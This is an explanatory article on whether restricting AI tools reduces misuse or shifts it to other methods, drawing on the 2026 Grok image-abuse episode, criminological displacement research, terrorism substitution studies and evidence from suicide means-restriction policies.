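# Does restricting AI tools reduce misuse or shift it to older methods?

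## What displacement is and how it is counted

Displacement is harm that moves to another method, place, time or tool after someone restricts the first one. Economists and suicide researchers call it substitution. Criminologists have studied it for decades, because a lock or a street camera prevents little crime if burglars go next door. The same can happen with AI tools, which some people use to make sexual images of others without consent, write scam messages or seek help with weapons. When a company or a government restricts such a tool, some of those people stop, some get around the restriction, and some turn to something else. How much harm the restriction prevents depends on the size of each group and on how much damage the substitutes do.

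A large, public example occurred on the social network X in January 2026. Anyone on X could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to alter a photograph in another user's post, and it would publish the result in the same thread. In late December, many users began asking it to undress women, and some children. The New York Times (2026), using an analytics firm's data, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European group AI Forensics, covers a sample of 20,000 of the images, 53% of which showed people in minimal attire. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's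 *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of the users who had been requesting such images presumably gave up, but others carried on. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. They confirmed 1,526 (3.05%) in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. (The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.) This figure isn't comparable with AI Forensics' earlier 53%, because AI Forensics counted every scantily dressed figure, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests of one kind.

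Users had many other tools to turn to. AI Forensics noted that Grok Imagine, a separate xAI product, was still producing far more explicit material than the Grok account on X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into nude images and together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It traced 1.3 million visits back to X, but a visit from X does not show whether the person had first tried Grok and been refused.

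### The terms

A *restriction* is any measure that makes a tool harder to get or to use for harm, such as a ban, a refusal built into a model, an identity check or the closure of a service. X's paywall and its block on edits are both restrictions. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell call measures that keep a harmful ability out of people's hands "capabilities interventions", as distinct from later steps such as taking the images off social media or prosecuting whoever made them. They warn that these interventions almost always get in the way of some lawful use, which a count of harm alone leaves out.

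*Evasion* is continued use of the restricted tool in spite of the restriction. *Desistance* is giving up the harmful act instead of evading or switching. The European Crime Prevention Network, in EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), calls it the "ceasing of crime" and names it as one of two outcomes that frequently outweigh displacement. (The reasons why one person stops and another switches need a discussion of their own.)

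*Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. Changes of tactic matter most for AI, since a harasser who loses one image tool usually still has the same victim in mind. *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a review from CREST, a British centre for security research, includes a sixth form, in which new offenders step in when an opportunity opens for them. The policing guide calls this replacement instead, because the original offenders have not been displaced. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but anyone adding up harm has to decide whether to count the new offenders.

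Counting displacement also requires defining "the tool." A user who moves from the Grok account on X to Grok Imagine has switched tools if the restriction covers only the account, but has evaded the restriction if it covers everything xAI offers.

It matters a good deal whether people who switch go to an older method or to another AI tool. An *older method* is a way people did a harm before generative AI: web search, photo editing, or scam messages written by hand. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces faked sexual pictures back through Photoshop to darkroom composites, and people still use the older methods. One forum in the study has 43,981 posts tagged as AI-generated images and 10,566 tagged as pictures that somebody digitally altered to resemble a different person. A harasser who goes back to photo editing loses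 speed and needs some skill, while one who moves to another AI tool may lose almost nothing. That tool may be a *hosted model*, which runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse, monitor or cut off use. It may also be an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

*Marginal uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with the best alternative they would otherwise use. *Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds to that already posed by existing ones. For example, generative AI as a whole may add a great deal of risk compared with photo editing, while any single image generator gives its users little uplift because a dozen others work as well. Restricting only that generator would then prevent little misuse.

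*Diffusion of benefits* is the opposite of displacement, a fall in harm beyond the places or methods that a restriction targeted. Clarke and Weisburd named the effect and collected cases of it in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. A bus operator in the north of England put live cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three in a fleet of 80 double-deckers, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Schoolchildren knew about the cameras but not which buses had them. The AI equivalent would be a user who gets a refusal from one tool, assumes the others will refuse too, and never tries them.

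### Adding up the harm

Take all the attempts at harm that people would have made with a tool if nobody had restricted it, and set the harm from those attempts at 1. After the restriction, a share *e* of the attempts evades it and goes ahead on the same tool. A share *s* switches to an alternative that does *r* times as much harm per attempt. The rest never happens. The harm that remains is e + s × r, and so, before any diffusion of benefits,

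harm removed = 1 − e − s × r

Suppose that a fifth of attempts evade the restriction (e = 0.2), half switch to an alternative (s = 0.5), and the alternative does 40% as much harm per attempt (r = 0.4). Then 70% of attempts continue, but the remaining harm is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 of the original level, a fall of 60%. A critic who says most attempts continue and a company that reports a 60% fall in harm can both be right.

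Total harm rises only if e + s × r exceeds 1, which means r must exceed (1 − e)/s. In the example this threshold is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the alternative would have to be over 60% more harmful per attempt than the tool it replaced. The threshold is never below 1, because e and s cannot add up to more than 1, and it rises as more people desist. If r were 1.2 in the example, those who switch would do more harm per attempt than before, but total harm would still fall by 20%.

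Criminologists describe displacement as "benign" or "malign". In the policing guide, it is benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign when the move makes matters worse. In the guide's example, which uses only the number of crimes, 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more nearby leave a net reduction of 50.

The formula is true by definition, so it does not predict what people will do. The figures in the example are invented, and the hard part in practice is estimating e, s and r. The formula does show which quantities are needed to support a claim about displacement, and it helps identify where a single number combines several of them.

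The switching term is a sum over destinations. Suppose the half who switch are made up of 30% of all attempts that go back to photo editing, at a tenth of the harm, and 20% that go to another AI tool, at 85% of the harm. The first group adds 0.03 and the second 0.17. The total is still 0.2, but 85% of the displaced harm now comes from the smaller group. A restriction that also covered the second AI tool might remove most of that harm.

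The shares also refer to attempts, and counting people instead can be very misleading. The 1,526 conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users. The 170 users who had made more than one such request were 20% of the total but accounted for 56% of the cases. If a further restriction stopped everyone except them, evasion would be 0.2 when counted by users and 0.56 when counted by cases.

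It is seldom obvious whether r is above or below 1. Fontana and colleagues describe how making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private, and distributing it somewhere else. Grok on X merged them into one public act, often in a thread under the victim's own post. A user who moves to a private website has to distribute the picture separately, and many may not bother, which pulls r below 1. But pictures from other tools can be far more explicit, which pushes r up. The answer also depends on whether the humiliation of public posting matters more than the explicitness of the image, and no data set settles that.

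The crime literature has many percentages that could be mistaken for s. Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review, as summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, covered 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Researchers had checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times, and found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Only 49 checks concerned a change of tactics, and 22% of those found it. CREST counted whole studies instead of single checks, and found some sign of displacement in 38 of 69 and of diffusion in 30 of 33. These numbers measure how often researchers detected any movement, not how much of the crime moved, so a study that found a trace counts the same as one that found a large shift.

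### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The easiest thing to measure after a restriction is use of the restricted tool, and on its own it proves nothing about harm. In the bookkeeping above, that use falls by 1 − e. The other two quantities do not enter into it. The same 80% drop is compatible with each of these invented outcomes:

| Evade (e) | Switch (s) | Harm per attempt of the alternative (r) | Change in total harm |
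|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | none used | falls by 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | falls by 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | no change |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | rises by 20% |

A drop in misuse after a restriction is not always caused by the restriction. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought that filters had probably reduced "undress" images of real people, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. That seems likely, but the requests had begun as a craze, so some of the drop may reflect fading interest. The share of revealing images had also fallen below 10% by the time X announced its block, so some of the drop may be due to the paywall, to safeguards that X had not yet made public, or to the investigations that regulators were opening that week.

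Finding the missing harm elsewhere is even harder. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, argued that if thwarted burglars turned to robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable", because the rise in each crime would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in crime figures. Image abuse presents the same problem. If 400,000 people left X for the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count, they would raise those sites' combined monthly traffic by about 1%.

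Researchers have to estimate the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the restriction, because nobody can observe it. They can seldom assign a restriction at random, so they mostly rely on *natural experiments*. These are studies that compare groups affected and unaffected by a change the researchers did not assign, such as a new law.

An *interrupted time series* compares an outcome after a dated change with the outcome's own earlier pattern. Researchers take, for example, monthly counts for some years before the change, fit the trend and the seasonal pattern, and project them forward. They then look for a sudden step at the date of the change or a different slope after it. The design needs a steady period beforehand, and it cannot separate the effect of the restriction from that of anything else that happened at the same time. Grok's image count would make a poor baseline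 because it jumped fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next.

Studies often report results as an *incidence rate ratio* (IRR), the rate of events after a change divided by the rate before. A ratio of 1 means no change, 0.7 a fall of 30% and 1.2 a rise of 20%. In an interrupted time series, the denominator is usually the rate that the old trend would have reached, not the average of earlier years. If the margin of error around the ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Comparing the ratios for two methods doesn't show whether a rise in one offsets a fall in the other, because the methods start from different bases. Suppose deaths by a restricted method fall from 100 a year to 50, an IRR of 0.5, while deaths by another method rise from 40 to 52, an IRR of 1.3. The total falls from 140 to 102. Even if the restriction caused the whole rise, the 12 added deaths offset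 only part of the 50 avoided, leaving 38 fewer deaths a year.

A *synthetic control* estimates what would have happened to an affected unit without a change. Researchers take several units that the change did not affect and find the weighted mix that best tracks the affected unit before the change. They then use the mix to estimate what the affected unit would have done afterwards. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied this method to three forums in 2025, after the US House of Representatives passed a law against non-consensual intimate images and a large deepfake site closed within a week. They followed 48 weeks of activity and built a mix of each forum's other pornographic sections that matched its deepfake section before the two events. The gap between the deepfake section and the mix afterwards is their estimate of the events' combined effect, because the events were too close together to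 separate their effects.

The weak point is the assumption that the restriction did not affect the comparison units. Clarke and Weisburd saw this problem in an evaluation of cameras in London Underground stations, where theft and robbery also fell at nearby stations without cameras. The evaluators took that for coincidence. If it was diffusion of the cameras' benefit, the comparison made the cameras look less effective than they were. Displacement into the comparison group creates the opposite error. It raises harm there, so the estimate of harm without the restriction is too high, and the restriction is credited with preventing harm that only moved.

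## Why some people switch methods and others stop

Criminologists have two rival explanations of whether someone who loses a tool for doing harm will look for another way or drop the idea. In the older one, offenders have a fixed need to offend, so blocking an opportunity only diverts them. In the other, each offence is a choice that depends on effort, risk and reward, so a new obstacle leads some people to look for another way and others to stop. If the need were fixed, e and s would always add up to 1, but if offending is a choice, they can add up to less because some people stop.

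### Offending as a fixed need

The five forms of displacement in the policing guide go back to a 1976 article by Thomas Reppetto. His list covers the ways a blocked offender can continue offending, but not how many offenders do. People who expect nearly all of them to continue usually assume what Gabor, in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), calls a hydraulic model. In this model, biological, psychological or economic pressure drives the offender to act, and prevention can redirect that pressure but cannot reduce it.

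*Displacement*, an encyclopedia entry (Andresen, 2010), lists four assumptions behind the view that blocked offenders switch rather than stop, taken from the criminologist Steven Lab. They are that offenders need to commit a certain number of offences, are willing to change place, time and method, act rationally, and have alternatives. Economists would call such offenders' demand for crime inelastic, like a diabetic's demand for insulin, which doesn't fall when the price rises.

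The idea that offenders are rational is hard to reconcile with the idea that their need to offend is fixed. As Andresen points out, offenders who switch because the risk has gone up are taking it into account, so a high enough risk should make some of them stop. Offenders who ignored risk would have no reason to switch. They would keep trying to get past the same restriction, which is evasion rather than displacement.

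Gabor's own field test shows how hard it is to confirm the hydraulic view. In Nepean, a township near Ottawa, householders could engrave an identification number on their valuables and put warning stickers on their doors. In the patrol zone Gabor studied, 171 of 1,093 homes joined. Over 18 months, there were no burglaries in the participating homes and 34 in the others. Of three possible shifts, Gabor found statistically significant signs only of this one, from participating homes to the others. But the homes that joined had already had fewer burglaries, at 1.65 per 1,000 homes per quarter against 3.64 for the rest. At that earlier rate, 171 homes would have had fewer than two burglaries in 18 months, so a count of zero is weak evidence of a shift.

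### Offending as a choice

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, made the choice theory specific enough to predict who would switch to what. They used the term *choice-structuring properties* for what an offence offers the offender and what it requires of them. For thefts of cash, these include the likely takings, the skill and equipment needed, whether the thief needs accomplices or has to confront the victim, the risk of arrest, and the thief's moral view of the act. An offender will accept another offence as a substitute only if it is similar in the properties that matter to them. A burglar who takes care to avoid people is unlikely to become a street robber, even though both crimes pay in cash.

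A weakness of this theory is that it can explain any outcome afterwards, by assuming that the properties matched if offenders switched and differed if they didn't. It can be tested only if someone says beforehand which properties matter. A case in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* comes close to such a test. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some people claimed that the trade had moved to another drug market. But that market was much smaller and sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there.

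Economists have their own version, in which the offender has a fixed budget. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, model a terrorist group with limited resources. The group divides these between legal activities, such as propaganda, and attacks. It then divides the attack budget among methods until the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If one more attack by method 1 brings a gain of g₁ and costs p₁, the group settles where

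g₁/p₁ = g₂/p₂ = g₃/p₃ …

When a government makes method 1 harder, p₁ rises and a dollar spent on it buys less than a dollar spent on the other methods. The group moves resources out of method 1 until the ratios are equal again. They even out because each extra attack of one kind adds less than the one before.

A group with a fixed amount of effort can carry out fewer attacks after a restriction makes it switch methods. Take an invented group with 12 units of effort, and assume for simplicity that repeating an attack doesn't reduce its gain. A hijacking takes 2 units and brings a gain of 6, while a kidnapping takes 4 and brings a gain of 8. The group carries out six hijackings, for a total gain of 36. Airport screening then raises the effort needed for a hijacking to 6 units, and the group switches to three kidnappings, for a total gain of 24. Any restriction that forces a switch leaves the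 group worse off, provided it knew its options, since it could have chosen the second method all along and preferred the first.

However, the public's loss can differ from the group's gain. If each kidnapping kills more than twice as many people as a hijacking, deaths go up. Enders and Sandler therefore advise governments to steer terrorists towards less harmful methods and to make every kind of attack harder at once, for instance by cutting off their resources.

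### What evaluations of crime prevention found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 studies of situational measures, which make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. It found displacement about as often as diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the measure's target. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the two effects with the gain in the target area. In those studies, crime that moved to nearby areas offset only part of that gain on average.

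An earlier Dutch review of 55 studies had a similar result. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, 22 of the studies showed no displacement, and in the other 33 only some of the prevented crime had moved. If offenders had a strictly fixed need to commit crime, all of the prevented crime should have moved every time a measure worked.

The near tie between displacement and diffusion in Guerette and Bowers's review depends heavily on the checks for a move to another place. These made up 272 of the 572 checks, and diffusion appeared in 37% of them and displacement in 23%. In the other 300, which covered changes of time, target, tactic and type of offence, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Of the 49 checks for a change of tactic, displacement appeared in 11 and diffusion in 6. These numbers are small, but a change of tactic is what one would expect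 from a person who has lost a tool, and the evidence on it is less reassuring than the overall figures.

All these rates may also be wrong, in either direction. Evaluators are more likely to check for displacement where they already suspect it, which would raise the share of checks that find some. They may also mistake a change in policing for a change in offending. When police have fewer burglaries to deal with, they enforce other laws more strictly, and recorded crime rises for other offences although no offender has switched. Gabor calls this spurious displacement.

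The more serious bias probably leads researchers to find too little displacement. They tend to look near the original crime, because theory predicts displacement there and it is convenient to study, but a thief's second-best location may be a car park across town with a good bus service. Andresen makes this objection to a controlled study of drug dealing and prostitution by David Weisburd and colleagues, who found that crime had not moved nearby but that offenders had changed tactics. Offenders may also move to another police district, as EUCPN notes, or switch to crimes that victims seldom report.

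Even a nearby shift can go undetected. Andresen imagines nine neighbourhoods in a square. The central one has ten crimes a month and the other eight have five each, 50 in all. A prevention project cuts crime in the centre to five, but the other five crimes move to surrounding neighbourhoods, one to each of five. The total is still 50. An evaluator sees crime fall by half in the centre, but the rise from five to six in some places around it is well within normal monthly variation, so there are no statistical grounds for reporting displacement.

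According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement, but many of the evaluations had designs too weak to say confidently whether displacement had occurred. The reviews are therefore strong evidence against complete displacement as a general rule, but much weaker evidence about how much crime moves.

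### Airport metal detectors

Studies of terrorism avoid part of this problem because researchers can follow many kinds of attack across many countries in a single data set. American airports started screening passengers with metal detectors in early 1973, and Time magazine reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner in the first five months.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, measured how six policies affected different types of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the past numbers of every type, with added markers for the dates of the policies. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages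 increased. Stronger embassy security reduced sieges but, in the long run, increased assassinations, as attackers waited for staff to leave the protected grounds. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, describes the shift after the detectors as one-for-one substitution into other complex operations.

The attacks that replaced hijackings may have been deadlier. In a 2001 paper using data up to mid-1996, Enders and Sandler estimated that the detectors were associated with 5.62 more fatal incidents per quarter. Because about 41% of any rise carries over into the next quarter, the long-run increase is 5.62/(1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 per quarter. If that figure is right, the detectors stopped hijackings but increased the number of fatal attacks, an example of malign displacement.

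But this estimate may not be right. When Enders and Sandler added 14 more quarters of data, it fell to 4.71 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. When they dropped two policies that seemed to have no effect, it became 4.54 and was just significant. A model without policy dates, in which terrorism alternated between high and low phases, fitted the data better. Enders and Sandler are much more confident about the fall in hijackings, which was large and lasting.

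CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, which found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. When the reviewers combined hijackings with other attacks, the effect of security was not statistically significant. That result is consistent with complete substitution, but also with a real net change that the data are too noisy to reveal. Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It seems fairly clear that some terrorists switched methods, but it is still uncertain how many did and whether more people died as a result.

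### When to expect displacement

Terrorist groups and casual thieves differ in ways that, under choice theory, determine whether people switch methods. Displacement should be greatest where the motive is strong, a close substitute exists, switching is easy, and suppliers earn money by adapting. These conditions interact. Even a determined person cannot switch without a usable alternative, and a half-hearted one may switch if the alternative is free and obvious.

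According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career offenders and people with addictions are likely to find another way, while opportunists are more likely to give up. Offenders who want money will look for other crimes that pay about as well. Those who act out of emotion are less likely to switch to another crime once the situation has changed. In one London district, many women had taken up street prostitution because it was an easy way to earn money. When street closures and intensive policing made it harder, many left the trade, and researchers found little evidence that it had moved to other areas.

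A close substitute can undo most of a restriction's effect, even when the restriction works on its own target. Britain required steering column locks on all new cars from 1970. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars made up 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, yet the overall rate of car theft hardly changed. Thieves instead took older cars without locks, which met the same need and required the same skills. Cars without locks were bound to become scarcer as old cars left the road, so this shift may have been temporary. By contrast, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in a range of other crimes to which the fraudsters might have turned.

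Switching methods can take money, time and learning, and the outcome is uncertain. Offenders prefer places, targets and techniques they already know, so the less familiar the alternative, the less likely they are to switch. Someone who occasionally steals from a local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one after the local shop improves its security. Even a highly motivated offender needs time to learn a new method, so a restriction can have a large effect at first that shrinks over the following months. A short evaluation will miss that decline. In *Step 12*, Clarke and Eck advise predicting displacement by working out which change would be easiest for the offender.

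Suppliers can make switching easier for their customers. A person who wants to do harm may never find or master a new method alone, but a seller who lives off such customers has good reason to find one, and can then sell it to all of them. Removing a single seller may achieve little if demand remains, because others can take over the trade. In street markets, established dealers sometimes limit this by keeping outsiders off their territory, but online sellers have no territory to defend.

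## Suicide prevention: what happened when a method became harder to reach

Suicide is a hard test for the choice theory. Few acts seem to come from stronger inner pressure, so if the hydraulic model is right anywhere, it should be right here. Restricting one method would then change how people die but not how many. Researchers can look for a shift to other methods because national death records cover all of them. Crisis lines offer help to anyone who is thinking about suicide or is worried about someone else.

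### The British gas change

From the late 1950s to the 1970s, suppliers gradually replaced the toxic gas piped into British homes with nontoxic gas. They did this for reasons unrelated to suicide, which makes the change a useful natural experiment. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

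Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives counts from the same two researchers for a longer period. Together, the figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths moved to other methods. (The split for 1963 comes from the 40% share, so it is approximate.)

| Year | Deaths by domestic gas | Deaths by all other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
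| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Between 1958 and 1977, suicides by gas fell by 2,629 and suicides by other methods rose by 1,275. If switching caused that whole rise, it offset 48% of the fall in gas suicides. But more than half of the rise came before 1963. By then, suicides by other methods had risen by about 770 while gas suicides had fallen by only about 350, so switching could explain less than half of that early rise. From 1963 on, the rise in suicides by other methods equals about 22% of the fall in gas suicides. These percentages are upper limits as long as suicides by other methods would not have fallen anyway.

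The English and Welsh figures are hard to reconcile with complete displacement but consistent with partial displacement. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas deaths fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced that pattern. However, deaths by other methods generally rose over the same years, markedly so in some groups.

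In *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) looked more closely at who switched. Among women and younger men, a rise in deaths by one other method partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, deaths by that method rose only slightly and deaths by all remaining methods fell, even though they had easier access to the alternative than younger men did. Access alone evidently did not determine who switched. Gunnell and colleagues conclude that the effect of a restriction depends on how popular the method was and whether people find the alternatives acceptable, much as Cornish and Clarke's theory predicts for crime.

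Unemployment is one possible reason other methods became more common. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found a correlation of +0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980, and +0.70 from 1964 to 1974. If unemployment was pushing suicide up, gas detoxification prevented more deaths than the raw totals suggest. However, any two series that drift upwards for 25 years will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and largely indirect.

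The change to non-toxic gas had a smaller effect on total suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was already becoming more common in both countries and that this hid the benefit, but they could not rule out displacement. Lester reanalysed the data with regression models and found signs of switching to other methods in the Netherlands but not in Scotland.

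The Dutch figures show why the dispute is hard to settle. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) report in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* that gas suicides in the Netherlands fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while all suicides rose from 65.6 to 86.2. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, that would explain only about 14 of the 34, so there must also have been a background rise, as Clark and Mayhew said. But with a rise that large, the figures fit any amount of displacement, from none to complete.

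### National pesticide bans

Pesticides account for a large share of suicides in some farming countries, so a ban that works should lower the national total. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, a study of how Sri Lanka came to regulate pesticides, reports that the country's suicide rate was 17 per 100,000 people in 1977, 47 in 1995 and 24 in 2005. The government banned or restricted some of the most toxic products in 1984, 1995 and 1998.

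Better transport and medical care in Sri Lanka probably saved some people who would have died in earlier years. But the fall in suicide tracked pesticide regulation more closely than it tracked employment, divorce, civil conflict or total pesticide use. The weaker link with total use suggests that the fall depended on which products people could get, not on how much farmers used.

A second round of bans, between 2008 and 2011, gives a cleaner test. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* compares the years after these bans with the trend from 2001 to 2010. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1, offsetting about 5% of the fall. Total suicides dropped by 21%. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted (margin of error 574 to 1,389).

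South Korea banned a widely used pesticide in 2011 and 2012, and total suicides fell by more than the ban can easily explain. Lim and colleagues report that pesticide suicides fell from 5.26 to 2.67 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2013, while all suicides fell from 34.9 to 30.3. Suicides by other methods therefore fell by about 2 per 100,000. This is evidence against a shift to other methods, but it also means that something else was reducing suicide at the time, and it may have reduced pesticide deaths too.

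*Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide by pesticide in China* reports that the pesticide suicide rate fell by 60.5% between 2006 and 2018. Suicide by all methods also decreased significantly over two decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the bans with all of the decline, even if some of it would have happened without them.

*Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* reviews nine studies of pesticide bans from six Asian countries, all published since 2017. Pesticide suicides fell after the bans in all nine, by between 28% and 92%, but the largest fall was 60.5% in the six studies that modelled earlier trends. Only five of the nine measured total suicides, which are needed to tell whether people switched to other methods. Total suicides fell in four of those five, and the three that modelled earlier trends estimated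 falls of between 7% and 45%. The reviewers judged only one of the nine studies to have a low risk of bias throughout.

Taiwan's national total can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting displacement. Its pesticide suicide rate fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 2010, while its overall rate rose from 18.8 to 21.3 per 100,000. However, the overall rate fell at first and began rising only after 1993, during a period of economic change and higher unemployment. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* found no general switch to other methods, but it advises governments to check whether an equally accessible and acceptable substitute exists before restricting a method.

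### Comparing many restrictions at once

Because a change in one country can always have another explanation, Lim and colleagues collected 62 studies from 26 countries, covering restrictions on pesticides, household gas, vehicle emissions and medicines. For 29 restrictions, they could compare death rates in the year before with rates five years after, or ten years after for gases. The median change was a fall of 1.18 suicides per 100,000 people for the restricted substance and a fall of 0.09 for all other methods combined. If people had simply switched, suicides by other methods should typically have risen by about as much as those by the restricted substance fell, but they barely changed.

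Lim and colleagues also plotted the two changes against each other. They reasoned that complete switching would give a slope of −1, because each death avoided by one method would be replaced by a death by another. The slope was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were unrelated to the restrictions.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because the test could hardly have distinguished full displacement from none. The fitted line predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, and suicide by other methods rose and fell for many reasons. The middle half of the changes in other methods ran from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65, a much wider range than for the restricted methods (falls of 2.03 to 0.46). Unrelated variation that large flattens the line. A rough calculation from these ranges suggests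 that even complete switching would have produced a slope of around −0.2, which is within the margin of error.

Changes in suicide by other methods also differed by type of restriction. After the gas changes, suicide by other methods rose in 8 of the 13 countries with enough data, by 25% to 66%. After pesticide bans and licensing rules, it fell in two of the six countries with data and did not clearly change in the other four. Lim and colleagues think the gas results reflect a general rise in suicide by other methods between 1960 and 1975, and the Dutch and English figures partly support this. However, only 4 of the 62 studies used an interrupted time series.

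Results also depended on how widely a restriction applied. Pesticide bans worked more often than rules requiring buyers to hold a licence. The gas change reached whole countries fairly quickly. Vehicle emission rules, like Britain's steering locks, applied only to new cars, and deaths sometimes kept rising after the rules came in.

### Restrictions at single sites

Some of the most direct evidence on displacement comes from much smaller restrictions, at places where suicides had been frequent. The question there is whether people go to another such place when authorities restrict access to one. Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, found 17 studies, all from high-income countries, that had counted deaths both at the restricted place and elsewhere. They pooled 16 of them, leaving out one that tested only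 a measure to encourage people to seek help. The table gives their results for measures that only restricted access.

| Deaths counted | Pooled IRR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected sites | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
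| By the same method, at any site | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

Deaths at the protected sites fell by about 91%. Too and colleagues could adjust for population size in only four studies, and there the fall was about 82%. Deaths at nearby sites, meaning those within 10 km or described as close, showed no change, but only six studies had data on them, and the margin of error runs from a 28% fall to a 38% rise.

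The 1.19 figure is not statistically significant, but the sites in that group had more deaths to begin with, so a modest percentage rise there could undo much of the gain at the protected sites. That group had about 110 deaths a year in total before the restrictions, and a 19% rise would add about 21. Deaths at the protected sites fell from about 78 a year to 19, or by about 60. (The two sets of studies overlap but are not identical.) A 58% rise, the top of the margin of error, would add about 64 deaths a year and cancel the whole fall. Too and colleagues point out that most of the studies didn't adjust for population growth, which inflates later counts, and that several individual rises were no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

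The best evidence on this worry is the ratio of 0.77 for all deaths by the same method, which counts protected and unprotected sites together and so includes any deaths that shifted from one site to another. If everyone had gone elsewhere, the ratio would have been close to 1. Deaths by that method fell by 23%, and the margin of error does not include zero change. This is good evidence that the deaths did not all shift to other sites, although some may have.

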